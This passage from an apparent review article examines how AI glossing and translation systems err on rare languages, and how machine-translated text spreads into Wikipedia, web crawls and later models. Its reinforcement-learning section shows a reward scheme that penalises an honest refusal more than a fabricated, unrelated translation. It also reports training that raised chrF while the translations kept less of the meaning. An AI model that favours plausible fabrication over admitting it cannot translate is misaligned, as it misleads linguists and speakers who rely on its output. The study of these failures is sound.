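| Ordinary words seen 1–5 times in training | 3% | 43% |
| Grammatical morphemes | 92% | 87% |

The model supplied many word meanings that the small network had missed, but replaced some correct grammatical labels with wrong ones. A linguist who sees that the vocabulary has improved may not think to recheck the grammar. The exact percentages in the breakdown may not apply to the whole test set, because it covers only 381 morphemes, and the draft's accuracy on them averages about 67%, compared with 47% for the full test.

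Liang and colleagues also tried adding a list of morphemes and their meanings to the prompt, without a draft. Adding the 100 most frequent morphemes lowered accuracy for all four models, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the full list of about 1,500 helped only one model. The researchers tested a single prompt format and don't know whether the models used the list. Unlike CWoMP's list, a list in a prompt doesn't limit what a model can write.

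Shimoji's system for Irabu avoids inventing word meanings by predicting only grammatical labels. It chooses among 115 labels and inserts a placeholder wherever a word needs an ordinary meaning, so that the linguist can fill in the meaning. Trained on about 47 minutes of speech, it got 93% of grammatical glosses right when Shimoji supplied the correct part of speech for each morpheme, and about 89% without this information. A program that assigned parts of speech automatically was wrong for 12% of morphemes, which cancelled out the gain because giving the glossing model a wrong part of speech was worse than giving it none.

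### Working from a grammar's explanations

A general model might need fewer glossed examples if it could apply a written description of a language. Yang and colleagues tested this ability with LingGym, a set of 19,612 glossed examples from 18 published grammars. Each question blanks out a word and its gloss, then offers four choices. The wrong choices include a similar gloss, a word with a related meaning and a word from the same chapter.

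The table shows the accuracy of two models as the question includes more information. Guessing would give 25%.

| Information in the question | DeepSeek-R1 32B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 40% | 42% |
| Sentence and glosses | 48% | 46% |
| The above and the grammar's explanation | 66% | 57% |
| The above and an English translation | 81% | 74% |

The explanations clearly helped, but 81% overstates how well the model would gloss a new language. Both models beat chance when given only the sentence, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the models had seen some of the grammars in training. The translation can also reveal the missing word, and the explanation is what the grammar's author wrote about that very example. A linguist describing a language for the first time has no such explanation, and no list of four options that is certain to include the right one. However,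 the test left out the largest models of 2025, and newer models may well do better.

The best model made some mistakes that would be hard to spot. In Moloko, a language of Cameroon, it had to complete a sentence meaning "I see my three goats that you gave to me". It chose a verb form that means giving "to you" instead of "to me". In Ulwa, a language of Papua New Guinea, it chose *maweka* for "also" instead of *moweka*.

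### From a wrong gloss to a false rule

*Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* reports the clearest documented case of false grammar in automatic glosses. Three linguists, each with over ten years' experience of glossing their language, corrected GlossLM's glosses of 25 sentences. The Kotiria specialist found that the glosses seemed to imply person prefixes, which this Amazonian language doesn't have. The Zapotec specialist found verbs marked as third person, although in that variety of Zapotec a separate noun phrase or an attached pronoun expresses person.

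GlossLM was trained on only 297 examples of Kotiria and 28 of the Zapotec variety, and probably applied patterns from other languages. It also used labels that the linguists didn't recognise, such as NARR. None of the Kotiria training examples contains that label, but it occurs 314 times in examples whose language the training data doesn't name.

All three linguists said that glossing from scratch would have been easier and faster than correcting the output. They included the Arapaho specialist, whose language made up more of the training data than any other.

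A researcher new to Kotiria might accept the prefixes that the specialist rejected, especially if the model kept producing them. A repeated mistake looks like a grammatical rule with many examples, whereas random mistakes tend to contradict each other.

Even a low error rate can mislead a grammar's author who searches for a rare form. In an invented example, a collection contains 10,000 morphemes, and a rare suffix occurs 20 times. A glossing system labels all 20 correctly, but also puts the same label on 0.5% of the other morphemes. A search for the label then returns about 70 examples, about 50 of them false. An author who trusts them could describe the suffix as much more common than it is, or give it uses it doesn't have.

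Software can also draw conclusions from glosses. *Speaking of Language* (2026) describes earlier programs that inferred a language's case system or the order of its morphemes from glossed text. Spencer and Kongborrirak (2024), in *Can LLMs Help Create Grammar?*, had a language model draft formal grammar rules for Moklen, an endangered language of Thailand, from a dictionary and translated sentences. They report that it captured key structures, but warn of a possible bias towards English grammar. Rules based on incorrect glosses or sentences may repeat the errors without showing which examples the errors came from.

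A wrong gloss can also cause a grammar to leave something out. If new recordings contain a suffix that nobody has described, CWoMP will label it as one already on its list. A linguist who accepts the label may never realise that the suffix exists.

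## Errors in translation, with and without a grammar book

Specialists can find mistakes more easily in a gloss than in a translation, because a gloss shows which label belongs to each word. A translated sentence doesn't show which words the model translated correctly.

The damage from a mistranslation depends on the direction of translation. A mistranslation into English attaches a false meaning to a genuine recording, which a speaker can still correct later, while one into the rare language adds a sentence that no speaker said. It also matters whether the model relies on its training or on a grammar and dictionary the user supplies with the request.

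### Kinds of invented translation

Researchers first classified invented translations in systems built only for translation. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested M2M-100, a family of models covering 100 languages, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. They distinguish detached output, which has little or nothing to do with the source, from repetitive output, which keeps repeating a word or phrase. M2M-100 hallucinated mainly in low-resource languages and when translating out of English, with rates well above 10% in some directions. Retranslating with a second model seldom helped if it shared the first one's design and training data. ChatGPT, by contrast, more often answered in the wrong language, added extra text or didn't translate at all.

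Many inventions affect only part of a sentence. For *HalOmi* (2023), Dale, Voita and colleagues had people mark translations in 18 directions as fully or partly invented, down to single words. The annotators also marked where a translation left out part of the source. Earlier researchers had drawn conclusions about detection methods from one language pair, and these mostly did not hold across the 18 directions. A detector that works for German may therefore not work for Dinka, a language of South Sudan.

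Recent models still make errors of all these kinds. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested translations of 2,100 pandemic-related sentences between English and 36 other languages. The systems, tested in May and June 2026, were Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Kind | Model and direction | Meaning of the source | Output |
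|---|---|---|---|
| Detached | GPT-5.4, Kanuri to English | Extra surveillance powers need an end date | "The people have ten fingers and ten toes…" |
| Repetitive | Claude Haiku 4.5, English to Nigerian Fulfulde | Certain enzymes occur in the heart and liver | *ko'e ko'e ko'e ko'e…* |
| Partly invented | Gemini, Dinka to English | Several cities offered drive-in tests on 19 March | Many people had tests, and "they were all remembered in prayer" |
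| Off-target | GPT-5.4 and Gemini, English to Kurmanji Kurdish | All sentences | Sorani Kurdish, in a different script |

The partly invented sentence is the hardest to catch because the date and the tests in it are correct. The Kurdish mix-up is obvious to any Kurdish reader, but not to an English speaker who needs a leaflet translated. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini wrote Kurmanji correctly, so the larger model in a family isn't always the safer choice.

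### From Dinka and Kanuri into English

Invented translations were most common in Dinka and in Kanuri, a language spoken in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. In many cases, the output was invented for an entire set of conversational medical sentences.

Many of the invented translations had religious themes. GPT-4o translated a Nigerian Fulfulde phrase meaning "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." This is probably because religious writing makes up much of the available text. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) notes that large multilingual collections contain a disproportionate amount of it. The older system that turned a German film subtitle into a warning about souls had also learned from a religious text, the Koran.

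Other inventions were abusive. GPT-5.4-mini translated a Dinka sentence about screening patients with a fever as a claim that people are "lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred". A linguist who trusted this translation could attribute an insult to the person who made the recording.

Some invented translations stayed on the original's topic. A Dinka sentence stated that the World Health Organization doesn't recommend coveralls, but Gemini's translation stated that it hadn't approved masks. Given a Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama, Gemini apparently recognised only the country's name and wrote about the Panama Papers.

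Four people rated some of the translations by comparing them with the English references. For Dinka, all four rated the same 42 of Gemini's translations. Depending on the rater, 38% to 60% received the lowest mark, for critical errors or incomprehensible text, and 19% to 33% were usable. For Lingala, a Central African language that the systems handled much better, 7% received the lowest mark and 81% were usable.

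Better results overall also make the remaining errors harder to notice. GPT-5.4 translated the pigs and ducks in an Oromo sentence as sheep and donkeys, but translated the chickens correctly. Gemini translated the Fulfulde word for "fever" as "frog" in several sentences. Someone compiling a word list from those translations would find several examples supporting the wrong meaning.

Claude refused to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences and 35% of the Kanuri ones, often explaining that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. OpenAI's content filter blocked 28% of GPT-5.4's Dinka translations and 34% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Bansal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter was catching abusive content the models had invented or wrongly flagging harmless text.

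These results may be worse than those a careful user would get. The researchers asked for one line without explanations and didn't say the models could decline. They also switched off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning and used the cheaper Gemini and Claude models.

### From English into Dinka and Kanuri

Gemini returned nothing for 55% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Dinka and 79% of those into Kanuri. Claude refused 45% of sentences into Dinka and 37% into Kanuri. Gemini almost always gave an answer when translating from these languages, so its missing translations into Kanuri did not show how poorly it read the language.

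No speakers rated the translations into these languages. No system scored above 6 in either language on BLEU, the older score based on word sequences. A common rule of thumb is that translations scoring below 10 are almost useless.

### A translation system for 1,600 languages

Omnilingual MT, a family of translation models from Meta, covers more than 1,600 languages. Alastruey and colleagues tested it on Bible passages in 1,560 languages and used an automatic score to estimate how human raters would have marked the English translations. They call a language "passable" if the system would convey the core meaning of most sentences.

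By this estimate, the best Omnilingual model reaches a passable standard in 440 languages, while Meta's earlier NLLB-200 does so in 221. Each model reaches a higher standard, "good", in only about 130. Nearly all the progress is therefore in languages where a translation is right more often than not but still often wrong. A linguist working on one of these languages would get many useful translations, along with fluent mistakes that look the same.

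In translation from English, competing models' scores were near random beyond the easiest 300 to 400 languages, while Omnilingual's stayed above that level for about 1,200. Scoring above random is a low standard, and Alastruey and colleagues write that none of their automatic metrics can measure grammar or naturalness in such languages. All the models tended to write in the wrong language, so the researchers lowered most scores when a language identifier found a mismatch. They compared Omnilingual only with models that anyone can download, and used simple prompts that may have put some of those models at a disadvantage.

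A second test used newly written text in 275 languages. In the group with the fewest resources, an Omnilingual model scored 21.6 on chrF++ translating into English and 12.6 translating from English. The lower score is about what NLLB-200 got for Limbum, a language it had no usable knowledge of. Two larger general models, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3 70B, did slightly better in both directions, which suggests that specialised training helps little when there is almost nothing to train on.

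### The Kalamang benchmark

If a language has a published grammar, a user can put the book into the prompt. Kalamang, an endangered language of Indonesia's Karas Islands, has almost no written text but has a detailed grammar by Eline Visser. In 2024, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues turned this material into a test called Machine Translation from One Book, with 100 sentences to translate in each direction.

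*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results for translation from English into Kalamang. Tanzer's best system had a chrF score of 45.8, and a linguist working from the same material scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, later scored 59.1, higher than the linguist. But the linguist didn't speak Kalamang, and no Kalamang speaker judged the translations.

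Seth Aycock and colleagues then found that most of the gain from the book came from its example sentences and their translations. The model didn't appear to use the grammatical explanations when translating, although these did help it write interlinear glosses. Another study compared prompts in 16 languages. In all but three cases, GPT-4 Turbo translated better with only the dictionary and example sentences than with the full book.

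Shaw and colleagues repeated the Kalamang test with GPT-4.1. The model's chrF score was 17 with no material, 45 with the book alone, 57 with a set of parallel sentences alone, and 58 with both. Adding the whole book to the sentences raised the score by only one or two points.

### The Kanuri study

Shaw and colleagues tested whether such scores would hold up with harder sentences and native speakers as judges. They chose Kanuri, which has nearly ten million speakers but very little text online. Its 373-page reference grammar had never been digitised, so GPT-4.1 couldn't have learned from a digital copy. The researchers scanned it, corrected the scan by hand and extracted 2,001 example sentences with translations.

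All translation was from English into Kanuri. Each general test sentence contained a word from a Kanuri dictionary, and the humanitarian sentences contained health and aid terms from a glossary. GPT-4.1 always received the dictionary or glossary entries, with either the whole grammar book or only its example sentences. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 of the general sentences using the dictionary and grammar book. He worked out the structure of each English sentence, looked up the words, and read the relevant parts of the grammar before choosing word endings.

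Three native speakers produced the translations for comparison. To judge fluency, they saw two Kanuri sentences without the English, one from a native speaker and one from GPT-4.1 or the linguist, and chose the more natural one. They made 1,012 choices, none involving sentences they had translated themselves. To test accuracy, they translated both versions back into English, and an independent English speaker chose the one closer to the original in each of 506 comparisons.

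If a translation were as good as a native speaker's, judges would prefer it half the time. The study therefore doubles the share of preferences:

score = 2 × share of comparisons won

A score of 100% means that judges couldn't tell the translations from native ones.

| Test sentences | Translator and material | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | GPT-4.1, no material | 13.6 | – | – |
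| General | GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 17.7 | 9% | 21% |
| General | GPT-4.1, example sentences only | 19.2 | 15% | 29% |
| General | Linguist, whole grammar | 19.3 | 12% | 27% |
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, no material | 16.0 | – | – |
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 23.4 | 7% | 35% |
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, example sentences only | 24.3 | 9% | 35% |

The doubling makes the results look better than they are, since an accuracy score of 35% means that GPT-4.1's version won only about 18 comparisons in 100. Most of the differences between the whole grammar and the example sentences are within the margin of error, as are most of those between GPT-4.1 and the linguist.

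Shaw and colleagues take the linguist's similar result as a sign that the grammar is a poor basis for translation, not that GPT-4.1 failed to understand it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one linguist and one book.

Fluency was lower than accuracy in every row. When models translate into English, they nearly always write fluently, even if the translation is wrong. A native Kanuri speaker would notice that most of the Kanuri sentences sound odd. The people at risk are those who can't tell, such as an aid worker printing a poster.

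One of the general sentences was advice to keep away from anyone shouting in a public place. GPT-4.1's Kanuri version, translated back into English, read "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed." The native speaker's version translated back as advice to stay away when a person starts shouting in public.

GPT-4.1's translation is still advice about how to treat a certain kind of person, and "where meetings are being held" may be a remnant of "public place". But the shouting is gone, and staying away has become passing on information. The study prints only the English, so the exact mistakes in the Kanuri are unknown. The person who translated it back may have added some, since even a native speaker's "toad" came back as "salamander".

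A translation didn't have to be correct to win a comparison either. One English sentence described the tobacco flower as an ingredient for colouring teeth. The linguist's translation replaced the flower with "bitter tomato", but the judge still preferred it because the native speaker's omitted the tobacco and mentioned cleaning instead of colouring.

GPT-4.1 did better with simple sentences from a Kanuri textbook, scoring 27 to 33 on chrF. This is far below its score of 58 in Kalamang, so a good result in one language doesn't reliably predict results in another. Nobody judged the translations GPT-4.1 made without any material, so the study can't show how many errors the grammar or example sentences prevented.

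### Rewarding a model for using a dictionary

Several studies from 2026 train models to make better use of reference material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) had a model try several translations of each sentence and used reinforcement learning to make those with higher chrF scores more likely. Each prompt contained dictionary entries for the words in the sentence, a few similar parallel sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar.

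The researchers trained two small models on some languages and tested them on others. Their training raised Qwen3-4B's average chrF from 18 to 27 for translation from English into five unseen languages, including Kalamang and Dinka. Ordinary training on correct translations instead lowered it to 9, apparently because the model learned the training languages rather than how to use the prompt.

They also trained and tested the model with parts of the material missing:

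| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang (chrF) | Kalamang to English (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 35 | 38 |
| Without grammar | 33 | 38 |
| Without sentences | 27 | 29 |
| Without dictionary | 26 | 31 |
| None | 17 | 20 |

This agrees with Aycock's finding in both directions, although the model saw only two passages of the grammar at a time.

One published example of translation into English uses a Kalamang sentence that means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." Without reference material, the model trained by reinforcement learning wrote "Rustam sees and hears the sound." With it, the same model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", which is nearly right. The model with ordinary training wrote "Rustam wants to wash his hands", a smaller error that would be easier to miss.

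The two examples show that the material can help a model replace a translation unrelated to the source with a nearly correct one, but they can't show how often this happens. No speakers or other human raters evaluated the translations. The only evidence of improvement in translation into the unseen languages is the rise in chrF.

The reward could even encourage plausible errors. For each sentence, the training method compares a group of answers. If r is an answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, then

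advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model gives four answers. Two partly correct translations score 0.4 and 0.3, an unrelated sentence scores 0.1 because it shares a few letters with the reference, and "I can't translate this" scores 0. The mean is 0.2, and the advantages are about 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. Training would discourage the honest refusal twice as strongly as the unrelated sentence. Kalai and colleagues describe the same problem in ordinary benchmarks, but here it is part of the training itself.

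### Making new sentences from a grammar

A grammar can also supply training data. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash extract rules from three grammars. The model then made new sentences by replacing one word in an existing example and adjusting the endings. The researchers trained copies of the same model on these sentences, using 32 settings per language, and tested translation into English.

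| Language | Trained on real sentences only (chrF++) | Trained on generated sentences, average (chrF++) | Best setting (chrF++) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang | 12.7 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Tuatschin (Switzerland) | 26.4 | 25.4 | 31.7 |
| Mandan (United States) | 13.1 | 10.4 | 16.4 |

For Kalamang, a model given sections of the grammar in its prompt scored 27.8, higher than any of the trained models. For Mandan, 84% of the settings did worse than training on the real sentences alone. When trained on the most generated data, the Mandan model began to write grammatical labels instead of English. Some of the generated sentences were ungrammatical, such as those with a transitive-verb suffix on an intransitive verb.

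Again, no speakers judged the output, so the gains are only in scores. The method also creates new sentences in an endangered language, and nobody has checked them.

### Worked grammatical reasoning

Models may use grammatical rules poorly because a list of rules doesn't show how to apply them. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning over Grammar* with Xibe, which has about 30,000 speakers in northwest China, and Chintang, which has about 5,000 in Nepal. They tested translation only into English.

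A program took sentences whose structure linguists had already analysed and turned each analysis into a series of steps. For a sentence meaning "The old man saw my dog", the steps would first build "the old man" and "my dog" and then combine both with the verb. Each step explained the relevant rule and left blanks for the model to fill in with meanings. For comparison, another prompt contained the same dictionary entries and rules without the steps.

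The researchers also trained models to write such analyses themselves, first from finished examples and then with reinforcement learning. The table gives results for Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. A language model compared each English translation with a reference and scored how well it kept the meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Xibe, chrF | Xibe, judge | Chintang, chrF | Chintang, judge |
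|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt | 16 | 40 | 18 | 31 |
| Correct analysis in the prompt | 23 | 45 | 30 | 50 |
| Trained on finished analyses | 24 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 23 | 28 | 23 | 25 |

A correct analysis in the prompt raised both measures. The judge's scores for a larger Gemma model also rose, from 43 to 65 in Chintang and from 60 to 63 in Xibe. The judge only had to compare two English texts, which is much easier than grading Bashkir or Hitu, so these scores are fairly good evidence that the translations contained fewer errors of meaning.

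Training Gemma 4 E4B to write its own analyses raised chrF but lowered the judge's ratings. On chrF alone, the researchers would have counted this as an improvement, although the translations kept less of the meaning. (Results for the other models were mixed.)

Pei and colleagues read some of the trained models' answers and found that the models soon learned the format of a linguistic analysis but often got the content wrong, connecting the wrong words or choosing the wrong meaning of an ambiguous one. A linguist may trust a mistranslation more when it follows six tidy steps of reasoning than when it appears alone.

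The method that did reduce errors needs a correct grammatical analysis of every sentence. A linguist documenting a new language has to produce that analysis first, and by then can usually translate the sentence without help.

### Tests on artificial grammars

Aycock's finding leaves open whether models can't follow grammatical rules at all or only have trouble with the prose of a real grammar. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* addressed this with invented languages, whose rules each build a phrase in two languages at once. In a simple English and Japanese example, one rule is

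verb phrase → ⟨verb + noun phrase, noun phrase + verb⟩

A grammar that pairs the rules of two languages can, with the right vocabulary, produce both "open the box" and its Japanese equivalent, *hako wo akemasu*. GPT-5 was given invented grammars of this kind and no example translations. It was almost always right on small grammars and short sentences, so a model can translate from rules alone. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of rules to thousands, and noticeably in sentences of more than 20 words. A real language needs thousands of entries, and its grammar has exceptions and ambiguities that the invented ones lacked.

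Changing the word order made almost no difference to GPT-5's translations. It did worst when the target language marked person and number in its verb endings but the source language didn't, even though the test accepted any of the verb's possible forms. English verbs mark little of this, so translation from English into a language like Cree would face the same difficulty, and there a wrong form such as *nimîcisow* would count as an error.

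Unfamiliar spelling was even harder. When the invented words used Hebrew letters with vowel marks, GPT-5 translated no sentences correctly, although the grammar was no more complicated. The results suggest that a linguist should first check long sentences, verb endings and words with unusual letters or accents. The test didn't involve training models or preventing errors.

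## How errors spread through the web into later models

A linguist can correct a wrong translation in a notebook, but once somebody posts it online, it may become training data. This usually happens in four steps. First, someone who doesn't speak the language publishes a model's output. Second, nobody who could correct it reads it. Third, a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the page, and other software labels it as text in that language. Fourth, developers train a new model on the collection. Good evidence supports the first three steps, but researchers have measured the harm from the fourth mainly in languages with plenty of text.

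### The Greenlandic Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 340 language editions, each run separately by volunteers. In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, September 2025), Jacob Judah describes the Greenlandic edition, which began around 2003 and grew to some 1,500 articles. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, started managing it around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of it. Wehr thought that perhaps one or two Greenlanders had ever contributed.

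He had also noticed more and more articles that seemed to come straight from machine translators. They contained basic grammatical mistakes, meaningless words and sometimes random strings of letters. One gave Canada a population of 41. A visitor who didn't know Greenlandic might have noticed that error, but not a made-up word next to it.

Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia on 12 September 2025. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* notes that Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but that the edition never developed a viable community and attitudes to it in Greenland were seemingly negative. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Its machine translations came first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools like Google Translate. These tools "frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent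 the language", which a single active administrator had to find and delete. Any remaining articles were to move to the Incubator, Wikimedia's site for trial editions, rather than be deleted.

Volunteers working on four African-language Wikipedias also told Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know these editions well, but their figures are impressions, not counts. The magazine audited the Inuktitut edition itself and estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-made portions. That estimate leaves out the shortest pages and includes pages that are only partly machine-made, so it doesn't mean that machines wrote two thirds of the text.

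Small editions don't all go this way. The Inari Saami Wikipedia, which the next section discusses, is a well-known exception.

### What filters remove from Wikipedia

*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) applied three filters to every Wikipedia edition except English. The first deleted characters from scripts that the language doesn't officially use. The second deleted exact duplicates of other articles, and the third deleted near-duplicates. Together they removed 29% of the articles and 12% of the text.

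The second filter removed almost 60% of the articles in the Yoruba edition, many of which contained only the heading for references. In the edition in Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 pages about different places had the same text. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, nearly all written by a bot, and the third filter removed 80%.

The filters catch repetition and foreign scripts but not bad grammar, so a garbled Greenlandic article about Canada would pass all three if no other article resembled it. Tatariya and colleagues placed 113 editions in poorly resourced languages in the top tier of their quality ranking and took this as a sign of dedicated moderators. Because the filters miss bad grammar, an edition full of machine translations, each on a different subject, might rank just as high. The researchers acknowledge that machine-translated text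 is hard to detect in such languages without human evaluation. They cite earlier studies in which speakers often couldn't understand sentences from Wikipedias in Creole languages, and in which the Yoruba and Twi editions lacked necessary accent marks.

Wikipedia is often one of the few sources available to developers. Judah cites research that found it was the only easily accessible online text in 27 languages. It also influences which other pages enter training data. Developers used Wikipedia to train the language identifier in CCNet, a widely used tool for sorting web pages by language, and they often use it as the standard of good writing when filtering other text. If most of a language's Wikipedia is machine text, this software could learn to select more machine text. The study didn't test for that effect.

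### What crawlers collect

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a public store of web pages. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an early audit of such collections, found that human judges tended to rate the text lower in languages with less data. One common fault was text in a related language that the language identifier didn't cover.

*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) reports an audit by Google of its own web text. Google had collected text in 1,503 languages with little data, from a single sentence in Mape to 83 million in Sabah Malay. The auditors checked samples from 72 of them and gave each a score:

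score = correct + 0.5 × low quality + 0.3 × ambiguous dialect + 0.2 × wrong dialect

Each term in the score is a share of the sample, so a language with 70% correct and 20% low-quality text would score 80%. The median score was also 80%. On average, 16% of the text was in the wrong language. The score has no term for machine translation, so a fluent machine-translated sentence could count as correct.

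Such an audit can miss a great deal in a language like Yiddish, which has about a million speakers. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined the pages labelled as Yiddish in mC4, a widely used collection covering 101 languages. They looked for web addresses that marked a page as one of many automatic versions of the same site, ran a second language identifier, and checked hundreds of sites by hand.

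| Kind of page | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Machine-translated | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew, mislabelled as Yiddish | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other | 8,871 | 6.2% |

The measured share of machine translations is a minimum, because the method detects only pages that show signs of machine translation. Katz and colleagues replaced the collection with one of 915 million words, about four fifths of them from scanned books. Most languages that linguists document have no printed literature on that scale.

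Some of the tests that might reveal the damage are also machine-translated. Katz and colleagues took three of their Yiddish tests from a machine-translated collection because no equivalents written by Yiddish speakers existed. A model that had learned the patterns of machine-translated Yiddish could score well on these tests.

### How much of the web is machine-translated

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine translation across 90 languages by grouping 6.4 billion sentences from the web into sets of mutual translations. Sentences in the ten languages with the most data belonged to sets covering 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least data.

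Sentences found in many languages were also worse translations. An automatic quality score fell from 74.5 for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more, which suggests that machines produced most of the widely translated ones. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translations make up a large fraction of web text in the lower-resourced languages.

Part of this conclusion is an extrapolation. The quality scores come only from translations among English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The researchers could cover only the 54 languages with the most data when they calculated what share of all web sentences had a translation. Their finding that 57% of sentences existed in three or more languages applies to the translated sentences they collected, not to all sentences on the web.

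The subject matter was also skewed. Of the English sentences found in two languages, 22.5% were classified as conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1% of those found in eight or more. The researchers searched for the origin of 100 such sentences, and most came from English articles with little substance, on topics such as tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers had these articles translated in bulk to earn advertising money. A linguist who searched such pages for examples of a language would find few examples that described its speakers' lives.

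The pages date from 2017 to 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Thompson and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in languages that no translation system supports, which at the time included most rare languages. Fewer rare languages are unsupported now that newer systems such as Omnilingual MT are adding them, but these systems translate many of them poorly.

### Why a few hundred pages can matter

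In an invented example, outsiders publish 300 machine-translated pages in each of two languages, with 200 words per page. One language has 400 genuine pages online and the other has a million. Speakers of both use the word for "beaver" once in every 10,000 words. The translation system always uses the same wrong word for it.

| | Small language | Large language |
|---|---|---|
| Words written by speakers | 80,000 | 200 million |
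| Machine-translated words | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Machine share of the text | 43% | 0.03% |
| Uses of the correct word for "beaver" | 8 | 20,000 |
| Uses of the wrong word | 6 | 6 |

A model that reproduced these proportions would choose the wrong word 43% of the time in the small language and almost never in the large one. Inconsistent spelling makes the problem worse. If speakers of the small language spell the correct word in two ways, each spelling occurs about four times. The wrong word, with six uses, is then the most common form, and a model that always picks the most likely candidate will write it every time.

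The example can be extended to later models. Suppose a model gets 20% of words wrong even when all its training text is genuine, because it has too little. Suppose also that it repeats the errors in machine text in proportion to how much of that text it was trained on. If people then replace the old machine pages with its output, the next model's error rate is

new error rate = 20% + machine share × previous error rate

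With a machine share of 43%, the error rate rises from 20% to 29%, then 32%, and levels off at 35%. With a machine share of 75%, it would level off at 80%. In the large language, it would stay at almost exactly 20%. The formula is crude because it adds new and inherited errors as if they never fell on the same word. But it shows that the error rate depends on the balance between machine text and genuine text, so a few speakers who write regularly could keep it much lower.

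### Experiments with machine text

In the extreme form of this feedback, which researchers call model collapse, each model trains on the previous one's output, so errors build up and the output loses variety. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) cites earlier work showing that enough human text can prevent collapse, a result that fits the invented example. In its own experiments, the severity of collapse depended strongly on how the software chose among a model's candidate words.

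Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that collapse is most dangerous for communities with little data, because generated text can more easily swamp what they have written. The rarest features disappear first, which in documentation might include a suffix that occurs only 20 times in a collection or a word that only one village uses. Jarvis and colleagues also warn that software for removing machine text may delete genuine but unusual language. Their position paper bases its argument on existing theory and experiments.

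In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) compared small models trained on English text that another model had translated from 24 languages with models trained on text originally written in English. None of the models trained on translations predicted ordinary English web text as well as those trained on originals. With a gigabyte of training text, the perplexity was 15.3 for originals and 21.0 for the best translated set, which came from Swedish.

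The effect on grammar was smaller. One test measured how often each model gave a correct sentence a better score than an incorrect version of it. With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on originals did so 75.4% of the time, and the one trained on translations from Swedish 74.4%. With a tenth as much text, the models trained on three of the translated sets did slightly better than the one trained on originals.

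This probably understates the harm in a rare language. The translating model wrote good English, and Kunz points out that translating into English is easier than translating into smaller languages. A Greenlandic model trained on the deleted articles would also have learned from meaningless words. Even Kunz's smaller training sets, at 100 megabytes, were almost 4,000 times the size of Shimoji's Irabu transcript.

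Machine text can even help later models. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) describes Indonesian and Tamil models that trained first on machine translations and then on genuine text. They matched or beat models trained on the same amount of genuine text alone. In Tamil, 2.5 billion word pieces of genuine text after the translations gave better results than 5 billion without them. Training on genuine text after the translations also raised Tamil scores on a grammar test by 7 to 11 points, perhaps because it corrected habits the model had learned from the translations. Rare languages have far too little genuine text for this second stage.

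Tatariya and colleagues trained small models in 50 languages, once on each language's full Wikipedia and once on the filtered version, and had them sort texts by topic. Filtering changed most scores by less than five points. It raised the Cebuano score by 12 points but lowered the Acehnese score by 12, apparently because the Acehnese edition has only about 13,000 articles and lost more than half of them. When the researchers instead adapted an existing multilingual model to Acehnese, filtering raised the score by 8 points.

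So deleting poor text from a small collection can do harm as well as good, at least for sorting texts by topic. But a model can do this from a few key words, even if it has learned the wrong verb endings. The filters also left most translation errors in place, so the experiment mainly measured the effect of repetitive text.

The study found evidence that models have been trained on these Wikipedias. When the researchers trained DeepSeek further on small editions, it predicted the text accurately within a few hundred steps, which suggested that it had already been trained on that text. It still performed poorly in those languages.

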